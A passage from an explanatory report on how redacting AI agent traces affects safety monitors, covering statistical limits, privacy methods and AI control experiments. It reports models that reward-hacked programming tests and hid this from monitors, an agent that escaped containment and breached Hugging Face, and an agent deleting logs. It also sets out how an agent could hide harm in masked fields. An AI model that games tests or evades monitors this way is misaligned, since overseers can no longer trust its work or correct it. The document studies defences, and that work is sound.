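This reasoning does not cover comparison facts that draw on outside records, such as the bank's customer database. The right benchmark for those is a monitor that can read both the trace and the database.

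### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gives the general form of this argument. It uses the word "experiment" for any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. For a monitor, the unknown state is whether a run is honest or harmful, and the experiment is reading one version of the run's trace. One experiment is more informative than another if people using it can achieve every expected loss that the other allows, whatever actions they can choose from and however large the loss from each mistake.

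Blackwell proved that this holds whenever some procedure can turn the results of the first experiment into results of the second without knowing the true state. Statisticians now call this garbling. An exporter garbles traces in this sense because it applies the same rules to honest and harmful runs.

For two possible states, Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one experiment is more informative than another, some garbling turns the first into the second. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) adds that in the two-state case the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, which for a monitor are false alarms and missed harmful runs. One could therefore plot, for the full and redacted versions of a trace, the highest true positive rate that any monitor could achieve at each false positive rate. If the two curves coincide, an ideal monitor would perform equally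 well on both versions, however the operator weighs false alarms against missed harm.

Of two redacted versions of a trace, neither may be better for every operator. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Blackwell's ranking is only a partial order. One version may be better for an operator who accepts few false alarms and worse for one who accepts many.

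### The gap between honest and harmful traces

Blackwell's theorem ranks versions of a trace but does not measure the difference between them. The total variation distance between honest and harmful traces is one measure of how much evidence a version contains. For any list of possible redacted traces, some share of harmful runs and some share of honest runs will produce a trace on the list. The total variation distance is the largest difference between those two shares that any list could give. It is 0 if honest and harmful runs produce every redacted trace equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one.

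A monitor's decisions amount to such a list, since it flags some traces and not others. The share of harmful runs on its list is its true positive rate, and the share of honest runs is its false positive rate. No list can give a larger difference than the total variation distance, so:

- true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The limit also holds for a monitor that makes some decisions at random, because its rates are averages over several lists. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove the limit for monitors that read one step of an agent's work at a time, and emphasise that it applies however capable the monitor is. The only way to raise it is therefore to change what the monitor sees. In their experiments, a wider view did not always restore detection, because the monitor also needed the evidence in a form it could interpret.

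Redaction can reduce the total variation distance but cannot increase it. For any list of redacted traces, someone with the originals could list every full trace that becomes one of them when redacted. That list would cover the same share of traces with sabotage, and the same share of traces without it, as the redacted list does.

### A worked example

Suppose that after redaction, 60% of harmful runs still have traces that no honest run ever produces, and the other 40% look exactly like honest runs. The operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

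An ideal monitor flags all of the unmistakable runs. It cannot tell the others from honest runs, so it has to flag them at the same rate, 1%. Its true positive rate is therefore:

- 60% + (40% × 1%) = 60.4%

The total variation distance in this example is 0.6, so the general limit allows a true positive rate of up to 61%. The monitor falls slightly short of that limit because its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by the full 60 percentage points only when it raises no false alarms.

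These figures depend on the mix of harmful runs as well as on the redaction. If an agent always chooses the second kind of harm, the true positive rate falls to 1%, the same as the false positive rate, so the monitor does no better than flagging runs at random.

The rarity of harm also means that nearly all the alerts reviewers see are false. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.604 real alerts for every 10,000 runs, so about 0.6% of its alerts are real.

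| Harmful runs that look honest | Best true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.99% |
| 40% | 60.4% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 0.11% |
| All | 1% | 0.01% |

Accepting false alarms improves detection very little here. The monitor would catch 60% of harmful runs with no false alarms by flagging only the unmistakable ones. For every 2.5 million runs, also flagging 1% of the rest would catch one more harmful run and raise about 25,000 false alarms. Real monitors rarely separate the clear cases this cleanly, so reviewers may have to open every alert to find the harmful runs.

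A larger total variation distance does not always mean a better export. Suppose a second export preserves only one useful warning sign, which appears in 95% of harmful runs and 20% of honest ones. The distance is 0.75, compared with 0.6 in the first example. But to keep the false positive rate at 1%, a monitor could flag only one in 20 of the runs with the sign, so it would catch just 4.75% of harmful runs. At a false positive rate of 20%, the second export would be better, because a monitor would catch 95% of harmful runs instead of 68%, but few operators could review that many alerts if harm is rare.

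### When redaction costs nothing

Redaction does not make an ideal monitor worse at detecting sabotage if the removed content adds no evidence to what remains. This is the case when a monitor that has estimated from the redacted trace how likely a run is to be harmful would never change its estimate after reading the original.

With the misdirected statement, the customer's name usually adds nothing once the monitor knows that the recipient is the wrong person. But if harmful agents tended to target wealthy customers, a wealthy customer's name would be slight evidence of harm.

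The amount of text removed is a poor guide to how much a monitor loses. Blackwell proved that a summary giving only the relative likelihood of an observation under each possible state allows the same decisions as the observation itself. With two states, that summary is a single number. An exporter could in theory replace a long trace with the statement that a harmful run is 50 times as likely to produce it as an honest one, and an ideal monitor would lose nothing. But to calculate that number, the exporter would have to read the evidence before removing it and would already be an ideal monitor itself.

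*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a trace must supply for a monitor to reach a given accuracy. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If honest and harmful runs are equally common, the minimum is 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%. A single well-chosen comparison fact could therefore be enough even when many pages of text might not be.

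They also limit the loss from hiding part of the record. They compare an ideal monitor that sees a model's final output with one that sees only the prompt and chain of thought. The same argument works for redacted content:

- loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × further information about harm in the hidden part)

"Further" means beyond what the visible part already reveals. The formula measures this further information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and if there is none, the loss is zero. The formula is less useful for estimating the size of a loss when harm is rare, because an operator then learns little from accuracy. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alert is still 99.99% accurate.

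Redaction can also leave a monitor's performance unchanged simply because the monitor ignores the content. A metadata-only version of Xu and colleagues' diagnostic rules made identical decisions in all 240 runs under eight exports that kept the full metadata. The same redaction might still have greatly weakened a monitor that could use the content.

### The limit set by differential privacy

Some privacy methods deliberately make individual cases hard to tell apart. The best-known is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation hardly depends on any one person's record. A randomised method is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one record, any set of possible outputs is at most e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At an ε of 0.1, the probabilities can differ by up to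 about 10%, and at an ε of 1 by up to a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose an exporter applied this guarantee to single runs, treating each run as one record. It would have to add enough randomness that any run could have produced almost any export with a similar probability. Whatever exports a monitor chose to flag, a harmful run would be at most e^ε times as likely as an honest one to produce one of them. This gives a strict limit:

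- true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved the equivalent result for statistical tests for identifying a record in a protected database. With an ε of 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor can catch at most 2.7% of harmful runs.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows that differential privacy is equivalent to a pair of limits on false alarms and missed detections. The second limit is stricter when ε is large, as in the last row of the table.

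| ε | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

ε would have to be at least 4.1 to allow the 60.4% in the worked example. At that value, one run could be 60 times as likely as another to produce a given export, which is weak protection.

Wherever the operator sets the monitor's threshold, an alert can multiply the odds that a run is harmful by at most e^ε. With an ε of 1 and one harmful run in 10,000, fewer than three in every 10,000 alerts would be real. Further analysis of the export cannot raise this limit, since Wasserman and Zhou show that anything calculated from differentially private data keeps the same guarantee. Several separately randomised exports of the same run could raise it, but they would also weaken the protection. Five exports with an ε of 1 each may protect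 a run no better than one export with an ε of 5.

Differential privacy works much better for aggregate statistics. Suppose a bank publishes how many of its 10,000 runs sent an email outside the company. One run changes the count by at most one, so at an ε of 1 the bank can hide any single run by adding random noise with an average size of about one. If the true count is 400, the published figure will still be close to 400. An alert, however, depends on what happened in one run, which is exactly what the noise hides.

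Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call finding unusual records and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks" for this reason. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, calculate the minimum error when adding or removing one record changes the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. In one of the two cases, a differentially private method must have an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at an ε of 1.

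Researchers have eased this conflict by changing which differences the guarantee must hide. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, study how to search a network of contacts for a small group, such as suspected terrorists or people with an infectious disease. They protect everyone else's contacts but not those between members of the group. In tests on two large social networks, their private search found almost as many members as an ordinary search. Asif and colleagues protect every record that is normal or would become normal after a small change to the database, so only clear anomalies receive weaker protection.

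A similar change could suit agent traces, because operators usually redact them to protect customers, not to hide what the agent did. The guarantee could require only that an export look much the same if another customer replaced A throughout the run. That substitution would not turn an honest run into a harmful one or change whether the requested customer matches the recipient, so the limit on the true positive rate would no longer apply. The earlier work on networks and databases suggests that such a guarantee is possible but does not test one on agent traces.

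### Ideal and real monitors

Blackwell's theorem compares the best possible use of each version of a trace, which no real monitor achieves. A language model may miss one wrong address among thousands of lines, or notice it but accept a poor excuse. A real monitor can therefore do better with a well-chosen extract than with the full trace without contradicting the theorem, as one model did when Zhu and Pu asked it to locate the origin of failures.

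Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall of a real monitor into two parts. The "information gap" is its failure to infer from the agent's reasoning what the agent will do. The "elicitation error" is its failure to judge a known action correctly, for example because its instructions are ambiguous or a misleading justification distracts it. They expect the elicitation error to be larger for current language models, which have limited ability to hide messages in their reasoning. An extract could reduce this error by leaving out distracting material, but it could also leave out the context that makes an action look wrong.

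They also distinguish the information in a text from the information that a particular reader can use. Processing a text can increase the usable information even though it cannot add to the total. Suppose a trace contains the recipient's address in encoded form and the requested customer's address in plain text. The full trace contains the evidence of a mismatch, but a weak monitor may not decode it. A comparison fact stating that the two addresses differ contains less information but makes the mismatch obvious. The monitor with less information can perform better if this advantage outweighs any errors it makes in using the extract.

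This is a good reason to prepare extracts, but a weaker reason to withhold the full trace. A monitor with both could read the extract first and consult the full trace if any doubt remained. Extracts may also become less useful as models improve, because a stronger monitor is less likely to overlook evidence in a long trace, though it still could not recover evidence that redaction had removed.

### Measuring the cost for a given deployment

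An operator cannot calculate the total variation distance for its own traces, because it does not know every way a run could be harmful or how often each would occur. It can instead run a paired test by exporting the same honest and harmful runs in full and in redacted form, and tuning a monitor separately for each form. It would then compare the monitors' true positive rates at a false positive rate its reviewers can handle.

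Redaction may also increase false alarms. When Xu and colleagues redacted their traces with Presidio, the diagnostic program raised two false alarms in the 30 runs without a fault. An operator would need many more honest runs to measure the false positive rate precisely. With 10,000, it could measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. With 100 harmful runs, it could measure a true positive rate of 60% only to within about 10 points. Comparing the alerts for each run with and without redaction would make smaller differences easier to detect.

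The test should report the true positive rate for each kind of harm separately. An average of 60% could combine kinds that the monitor always catches with kinds it catches only 1% of the time. That average would be a poor guide to how often the monitor catches an agent that always chooses one of the rarely caught kinds.

When a monitor does poorly on a redacted trace, the evidence may still be there for a better monitor to find. To check whether redaction removed it, the operator could copy ordinary honest runs and make each copy harmful by changing one detail, such as the recipient. If the exporter produces the same output for the copy and the original, no monitor can use that output to tell them apart. The share of realistic harmful runs for which this happens corresponds to the 40% in the worked example, and it limits what even an ideal monitor could achieve.

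The honest and harmful test runs should also resemble each other in ways unrelated to the harm, such as length. Hu and Wang examined R-Judge, a collection of agent records for testing safety monitors. A program that used only the length of each record achieved an AUC of 0.94, but it did no better than chance when the harmful and harmless records had matching lengths. In a test with this flaw, a monitor could seem to detect harm almost as well from a metadata-only export as from the full record.

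The same results can also set a minimum on an export's privacy loss. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains that if a test reliably exceeds the limit set by differential privacy, the true privacy loss must be greater than the stated ε. For example, if a monitor catches 30% of harmful runs at a false positive rate of 1%, the export's ε for single runs must be at least 3.4. The operator could test customer privacy in a similar way, by measuring how well an attacker can tell one customer's exported runs from another's. A good export would let the monitor separate harmful runs from honest ones while that attacker did little better than chance.

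## Whether an agent can conceal harm in redacted fields

An agent that knows what the exporter masks could choose the harms that a monitor is worst at catching. For example, if the exporter replaces every email address, the agent could favour harms that depend only on an email address. However, an agent can exploit only some of the masked fields this way.

### Four conditions

A masked field helps a harmful agent only if all of the following are true:

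- The field's content affects the outcome. An email address determines who receives a statement, but a reference number that nobody uses changes nothing.
- The agent chooses the content. For example, it types the recipient's address itself instead of leaving the email system to look it up.
- The agent can predict that the exporter will mask the content.
- No other check sees the content, such as a filter on the bank's email server.

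The misdirected statement could meet all four. Removing any one reduces the danger, though often not to zero. Suppose the email tool accepts only an account number and looks up the address in the bank's database. The agent can no longer enter `x@example.com`, but it could still give another customer's account number. If the email server also blocks any recipient who isn't the requested customer, the monitor no longer needs to read the address to prevent this harm.

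An agent that can't predict which fields will be masked can still escape notice by luck. If it sends a statement to the wrong person, the monitor sees the same placeholders whether or not the agent knew they would be there. But the agent can't plan around rules it doesn't know, so some of its harms will probably fall in fields the monitor can read. Operators shouldn't rely on agents not knowing the rules, since several tracing companies publish their defaults.

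A field that no software acts on can also cause harm if an outsider can read it. For example, a comment on a public web page changes nothing in the bank's systems, but it harms a customer if it reveals their balance.

### Masked fields in network traces

Older evidence on which fields matter comes from network security. Organisations investigating an attack together may share packet traces, which record the messages their computers exchanged, and may anonymise them first. An intrusion detection system such as Snort then checks the traffic against a set of rules and raises alerts.

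In *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, Lakkaraju and Slagell (2007) ran the intrusion detector Snort on one day of traffic from a simulated network under attack, and it raised 81 alerts. They then ran Snort again for each of 152 combinations of a field and a method of anonymising it.

| Anonymised field | Average number of the 81 alerts lost |
|---|---|
| TCP destination port | 77.7 |
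| TCP flags | 76 |
| TCP source port | 75.5 |
| Source IP address | 72 |
| Destination IP address | 72 |
| TCP acknowledgement number | 20 |
| TCP sequence number | 8 |
| Timestamp, in seconds | 1.2 |
| Each of 14 other fields | 0 |

TCP is one of the main protocols for carrying data between computers. A port number usually indicates a service, such as web or email, and TCP flags mark steps such as opening a connection.

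The choice of field to anonymise mattered more than the method. All five methods of anonymising IP addresses, including one that gave each address a consistent substitute, lost 72 alerts. This is probably because some of Snort's rules depend on which addresses belong to the organisation's own network. Pseudonyms in agent traces can hide the same distinction between insiders and outsiders.

Masking also created false alarms. Several methods replaced port numbers with zero, and Snort flags traffic on port zero, so alerts rose from 81 to as many as 923,033. A rule-based monitor might not recognise `[EMAIL]` as a placeholder, though a language model probably would.

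Yurcik, Woolam and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Trusted Sharing of Network Packet Traces Using Anonymization*, ran 91 similar experiments on 131 files of real traffic from a research laboratory. When they replaced the transport protocol number, which tells Snort whether a message uses TCP, with a constant, Snort raised 94% fewer alarms on average. Masking the ports had no effect because Snort's port rules could not have raised an alarm even with the ports visible. Those rules also needed the messages' contents, which the laboratory had deleted before releasing the data.

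An operator could make the same mistake by testing fields one at a time on a trace that is already partly redacted. Lakkaraju and Slagell criticised a related paper by Yurcik's group for having no unredacted baseline, since it used the same data.

Even a full baseline can only show how masking affects detection of the attacks it contains. Lakkaraju and Slagell lost no alerts when they masked the ports of UDP, the other main protocol, but their 19 types of alert all appear to concern TCP, so an attack over UDP might have given a different result. Both studies show which fields affected detection, but neither included an attacker who knew which fields the defenders would mask, so they don't measure how much an attacker could gain by planning around the masking.

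### Malware in encrypted traffic

Encryption is a closer parallel because an attacker can choose to use it. A network monitor normally can't read the content of a connection that uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Cisco's *Detecting encrypted malware traffic without decryption* reports that the share of malware samples using TLS rose from 2.21% in August 2015 to 21.44% in May 2017. Cisco attributes the rise to attackers evading detection, though legitimate traffic was also moving to TLS.

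Anderson, Paul and McGrew (2016), in *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)*, tried to detect malware from what remained readable in its encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers on about 225,000 malicious connections and as many from a company's network. Some classifiers used the sizes and timing of messages and the frequency of each byte value. Others used the unencrypted messages in which two computers agree on how to encrypt the rest. Malware tended to offer older and weaker encryption methods in these messages.

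| What the classifier used | Accuracy | Malware detected at a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, timing and byte frequencies | 98.9% | 1.3% |
| Unencrypted set-up messages | 98.2% | 63.8% |
| Both | 99.6% | 92.8% |

The strict threshold allowed one false alarm for every 10,000 correct detections. The first and last classifiers differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, but at this threshold one detected about 70 times as much malware as the other. An operator who chose between two exports by accuracy alone could miss such a difference.

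Detection was harder when malware varied its behaviour. The classifiers detected every connection from Virlock, a malware family that always used the same set-up messages. Dridex varied these messages, and the classifier with both kinds of information found 78.5% of its connections. Anderson and colleagues then looked for something about Dridex that stayed the same. Detection rose to 97.9% when they added one yes-or-no fact, whether the server had signed its own security certificate instead of getting one from a recognised authority.

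That improvement shows how much a single fact can add, but the researchers found the fact by examining connections their classifier had missed. They also acknowledge that an attacker could imitate ordinary traffic, although this takes continuing work. A year later, in an abstract listed by CPS-VO, Anderson and McGrew wrote that machine learning had been slow to deliver on its promise in network security. They addressed problems including inaccurate labels and changing traffic in their paper.

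Studies of encrypted traffic also show that a test can exaggerate how much masking lowers accuracy. In *SoK* (2025), a review of traffic classifiers, hiding strong identifiers such as addresses lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) found noticeable drops on all six datasets. But a classifier may only be recognising addresses it saw in training. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by comparing training and test data that shared all their source addresses with data that shared none. Sharing addresses raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points without masking, but by only about 8 points with it. Recognising old addresses is little help against a new attacker, so an operator testing redaction should use different customers and recipients for tuning the monitor and for testing it.

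### Lampson's confinement problem

An operator could try to check every field that an agent might misuse, but it would first need a complete list of them. Butler Lampson explained why this is difficult in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagines a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. There are three kinds of route:

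- storage that another program can read
- legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service
- covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's workload

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. One remedy is to have the customer, not the program, determine what goes into each channel, but this can take a lot of resources. Another, which takes fewer, is to accept some leakage and limit how much each channel can carry. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

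An operator can limit how much information an agent can put in a field. If the agent has to give a reason for each email, a free-text box can hold a whole customer record, but a menu of four reasons carries at most two bits of information per email, so masking the agent's choice would conceal very little.

Even a monitor with full access can miss a message hidden in an ordinary-looking value. Redaction makes hidden messages harder to detect only where the monitor would have caught them in the original, which weakens the argument against redaction based on hidden channels.

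### Where the comparison with agents fails

Snort needs the exact fields named in its rules, but a language-model monitor can sometimes infer a missing value from context. Masking one field may therefore reduce detection less for such a monitor than it did for Snort.

However, harmful agent runs are probably harder to detect from metadata alone than malware is. The malware in the 2016 study often used different encryption settings from the company's browsers. A harmful run by a bank's agent would use the same model, tools and network connection as an honest one.

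An agent operator's exporter can read every value before masking it, whereas a network monitor usually never sees the decrypted content. The bank can therefore run checks that would be impossible for someone watching encrypted traffic from outside.

### Keeping the exporter out of the agent's reach

Those checks are reliable only if the agent cannot alter the exporter or the raw trace. Security research often assumes that it cannot. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), for example, assumes that attackers cannot delete or change recorded events or falsify their origin.

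An operator has to make that assumption true. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent with broad access to a company's files to install updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

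Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes keeping the monitor and its records outside the environment where the agent works. Information would flow only from the agent to the monitor, which would write nothing to storage the agent can access. Lu designed this for tests of AI systems, but a bank could use it for an agent that sends statements. The trace should also record the address the email system used, not just the one the agent reported.

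The agent should not decide what counts as private, because that would let it choose what the monitor can read. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends a fixed policy for what to record, because without one the selection is arbitrary and whoever keeps the record has too much power. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) adds that a redacted version should identify the fields it withholds.

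These measures protect the record from tampering. They don't help if an agent puts a harmful value in a field that the exporter always masks, because that requires no tampering.

### Checks before masking

To catch such a value, a program has to examine it while it is still readable. The exporter can do this and pass on the result of a comparison, or a separate program can check the value before the agent acts. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a system in which rules select some of the agent's pending actions for a language model to examine. If the model flags the agent, the system blocks the action, stops the agent and writes an incident report.

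A check can also miss an error if it compares the wrong things. In nine runs of the language-model test by Xu and colleagues, faults that the researchers had introduced caused the agent to work only with another customer's records. In four of those runs, it also addressed its simulated notification to another customer. A program that compared the recipient with the owner of the records could have found a match. Comparing the recipient with the original request would have revealed the error.

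The simplest check is an allow-list of destinations that the agent may use. Lu points out that a network policy can block access to the public internet without any analysis of the agent's plan. An allow-list also works against harms that nobody has described in advance, as long as they require a destination that isn't on the list.

An allow-list prevents more harm when it contains fewer addresses. A list of all the bank's customers would stop the agent from sending A's statement to a stranger but not to customer B. A list made for a single run, containing only A's address from the bank's database, would stop both. Neither list would stop the agent from sending A a statement with altered balances.

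Lists also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an incomplete or outdated allow-list can give an agent more access than anyone intended. It also describes systems that check permissions only at startup, which lets an attacker later use an approval that should have expired.

### Random review of unmasked traces

An operator can also make the masking unpredictable by choosing some runs at random and letting reviewers read the originals. If reviewers open a share q of all runs, and n runs are harmful, each harmful run has a probability of 1 − q of staying unopened. With an independent choice for each run, the chance that reviewers open at least one harmful run is:

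- chance of opening at least one harmful run = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of runs reviewed | 1 harmful run | 20 harmful runs | 100 harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

Reviewing a random 5% of runs gives a 64% chance of opening at least one harmful run if there are 20, but only a 5% chance if there is one. Random review is therefore much better at finding an agent that repeatedly causes small harms than one that causes a single large harm.

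A reviewer who opens a harmful run may not recognise the harm. If reviewers miss it half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 harmful runs falls from 64% to 40%. They would probably notice a wrong recipient more often than an altered balance.

The 64% is the chance that reviewers find at least one harmful run. On average, they would open only one of the 20. But finding one would give them a reason to open the originals of the agent's other runs, if the operator had kept them.

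Randomly reviewing 5% of 10,000 runs means opening 500 originals, almost all of them harmless. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours. They would also expose the data of hundreds of customers who had nothing to do with any harm. With an automated reviewer, people would have less work and would open only the runs it flagged.

The operator can make better use of the same reviewing effort by opening riskier runs more often. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* suggests recording more detail for high-impact decisions, repeated failed tool calls and unusual communication between agents. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 statement runs send data to an address that the bank has never used. Reviewers could open all 200 and a random 300 of the rest. They would be certain to open a harmful run that used a new address, but would have only a 3% chance of opening one that did not. The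 exporter would have to identify the 200 runs before masking the addresses.

The agent must not be able to tell which runs reviewers will open, so the operator should choose runs at random after they end. Reviewers can therefore find harm in a run they open but can't prevent it in that run.

### Harm that leaves evidence elsewhere

Supporters of redaction can also reply that the most serious harms leave evidence outside the trace. If an agent deletes a database, the services that use it stop working regardless of what the exporter masked. This reply is convincing when someone notices the effect and connects it to the agent in time to limit the damage.

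Checking for the effects of harm works better for detecting destruction than theft. Lampson observed that a program that does its job badly leaves its customer with wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. If an agent copies a bank's customer list, for example, the bank still has the list. But sabotage can also be too slight to notice. If an agent makes a loan-scoring system a little less accurate, the bank may see only a few more unpaid loans, which could have many causes.

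An attack on another organisation may leave evidence in the victim's records. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not detect the breach for days. Philipp Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still reached an object containing 136 keys. The company found no bulk copying of its databases from the machines it examined, though Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove nothing left the company. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI and two independent firms published their technical reports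 on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

Someone also has to recognise the evidence. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own system for more than two months, but it looked like spam. An agent's actions can look legitimate because it uses an account the organisation trusts. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who approves payments through such an agent, leaving normal-looking logs that delay detection. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports a warning from the US cybersecurity agency that logs can also be useless in an incident if they arrive too late or leave out key details.

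The harm may be irreversible even if someone discovers it quickly. Lu notes that shutting down an agent may not undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information the agent has already sent.

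## What monitoring experiments show about partial views

An ideal monitor can never do better with less of a trace, but real monitors overlook or misjudge evidence, so only experiments can show how much they lose when they see just part of it. Most published experiments vary one part of the trace, the agent's chain of thought. An action-only monitor reads the tool calls, their results and the agent's replies. A reasoning monitor reads the chain of thought, alone or together with the actions.

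### How researchers test a monitor

The usual method is an AI control experiment, in which researchers tell an agent to carry out a hidden task alongside a simulated main task. The hidden task may be harmful or a harmless stand-in, such as solving a puzzle. A monitor receives the trace and a description of the main task, then scores how likely it is that the agent was also doing something else.

The researchers also collect honest runs, in which the agent did only the main task, and use them to set the threshold. With 200 honest runs and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the score that ten of those runs exceed. They then count the runs with a hidden task that score above the threshold. To measure what the reasoning adds, they remove the chain of thought from the traces, set a new threshold and count again.

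### METR's comparison with and without reasoning

In January 2026 METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a test of this kind. It used six main tasks that would take a person two minutes to several hours, such as looking up an election result on Wikipedia or completing a machine learning exercise. The nine side tasks were mostly shorter and included copying a line of text into a file and installing a program with a known security flaw. METR set each threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate.

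| Agent | Caught with reasoning hidden | Caught with reasoning visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

These rates are averages over several monitors, and they count only runs in which the agent completed the side task. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain the smaller difference for Claude. The monitors also often caught Claude without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. METR cautions that the two rows cover different sets of runs and are not directly comparable.

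If the GPT-5 rates held for the 10,000 statement runs in the earlier example, a monitor would catch about 10 of the 20 harmful runs without the reasoning and 16 with it. Either way, it would also raise about 500 false alarms.

The numbers are less certain than they look. METR had about 120 honest runs, so only six of them determined each threshold. It has also corrected the results twice, and the second correction, in July 2026, cut the difference for GPT-5 from 58 points to 28. METR had not trained or tuned the agents to hide their side tasks, and most of the agents behaved suspiciously. A monitor might catch fewer runs by an agent that was better at hiding its side task.

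METR also faced the conflict between monitoring and data retention in its own work. It could not get visible reasoning through access with zero data retention, so it ran the tests with visible reasoning only on main tasks that were already public. That left it with fewer runs for the condition it wanted to study.

### OpenAI's tests of reasoning monitors

In March 2025, OpenAI tested monitors on models that cheated on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, detected the cheating far better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI then trained models to avoid the monitor's alerts. With too much of this training, the models kept cheating but no longer revealed it in their reasoning.

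According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, the monitor succeeded because models often stated what they were doing. One example is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A sentence like that would help a reviewer of the misdirected statement more than the address would, because it would show that someone had tricked the agent and that the agent was not sabotaging the task.

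In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 simulated environments. They are of three types:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions, and check whether the reasoning reveals which one the model used.
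- Outcome tests use behaviour that the researchers can identify from the result, such as cheating on an impossible programming task, and check whether the monitor detects it.

Only the outcome tests measure detection of misbehaviour directly. A model could reveal that it used a hint without revealing that it sent data to the wrong person. But outcome tests work only if someone labels each run correctly. If a programming task assumed to be impossible can be solved, the test may count an honest solution as cheating.

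OpenAI found that monitoring worked better when the monitor read a model's reasoning than when it read only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

Its main score, the g-mean, is the geometric mean of the true positive rate and the share of honest runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

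- g-mean = √(true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate))

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. But the score gives both rates equal weight, which works poorly when harm is rare. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs at a 5% false positive rate scores 0.87. One that catches all of them at a 20% false positive rate scores 0.89, although the bank's reviewers would have to open about 2,000 false alarms instead of 500.

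An agent's reasoning helps a monitor most when the agent's actions contain little evidence. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), seeing the reasoning improved detection when an agent revealed its side task there but not in its tool calls. When a tool call plainly shows a wrong recipient, the reasoning may add little to detection, though a reviewer may still need it to judge intent.

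### Honest runs with the same pattern of actions

A monitor that sees only which tools an agent used, and in what order, can also raise too many alarms. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that searched the log of tool calls for a retrieval from the agent's memory followed by a sent message. Data theft that depended on a logged retrieval had to follow this pattern, but much ordinary work followed it too.

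In 4,160 runs with 13 models, the false positive rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%. If one run in 100 were an attack, fewer than 4% of the alerts would be for actual attacks. Leong had recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew that advice after these results.

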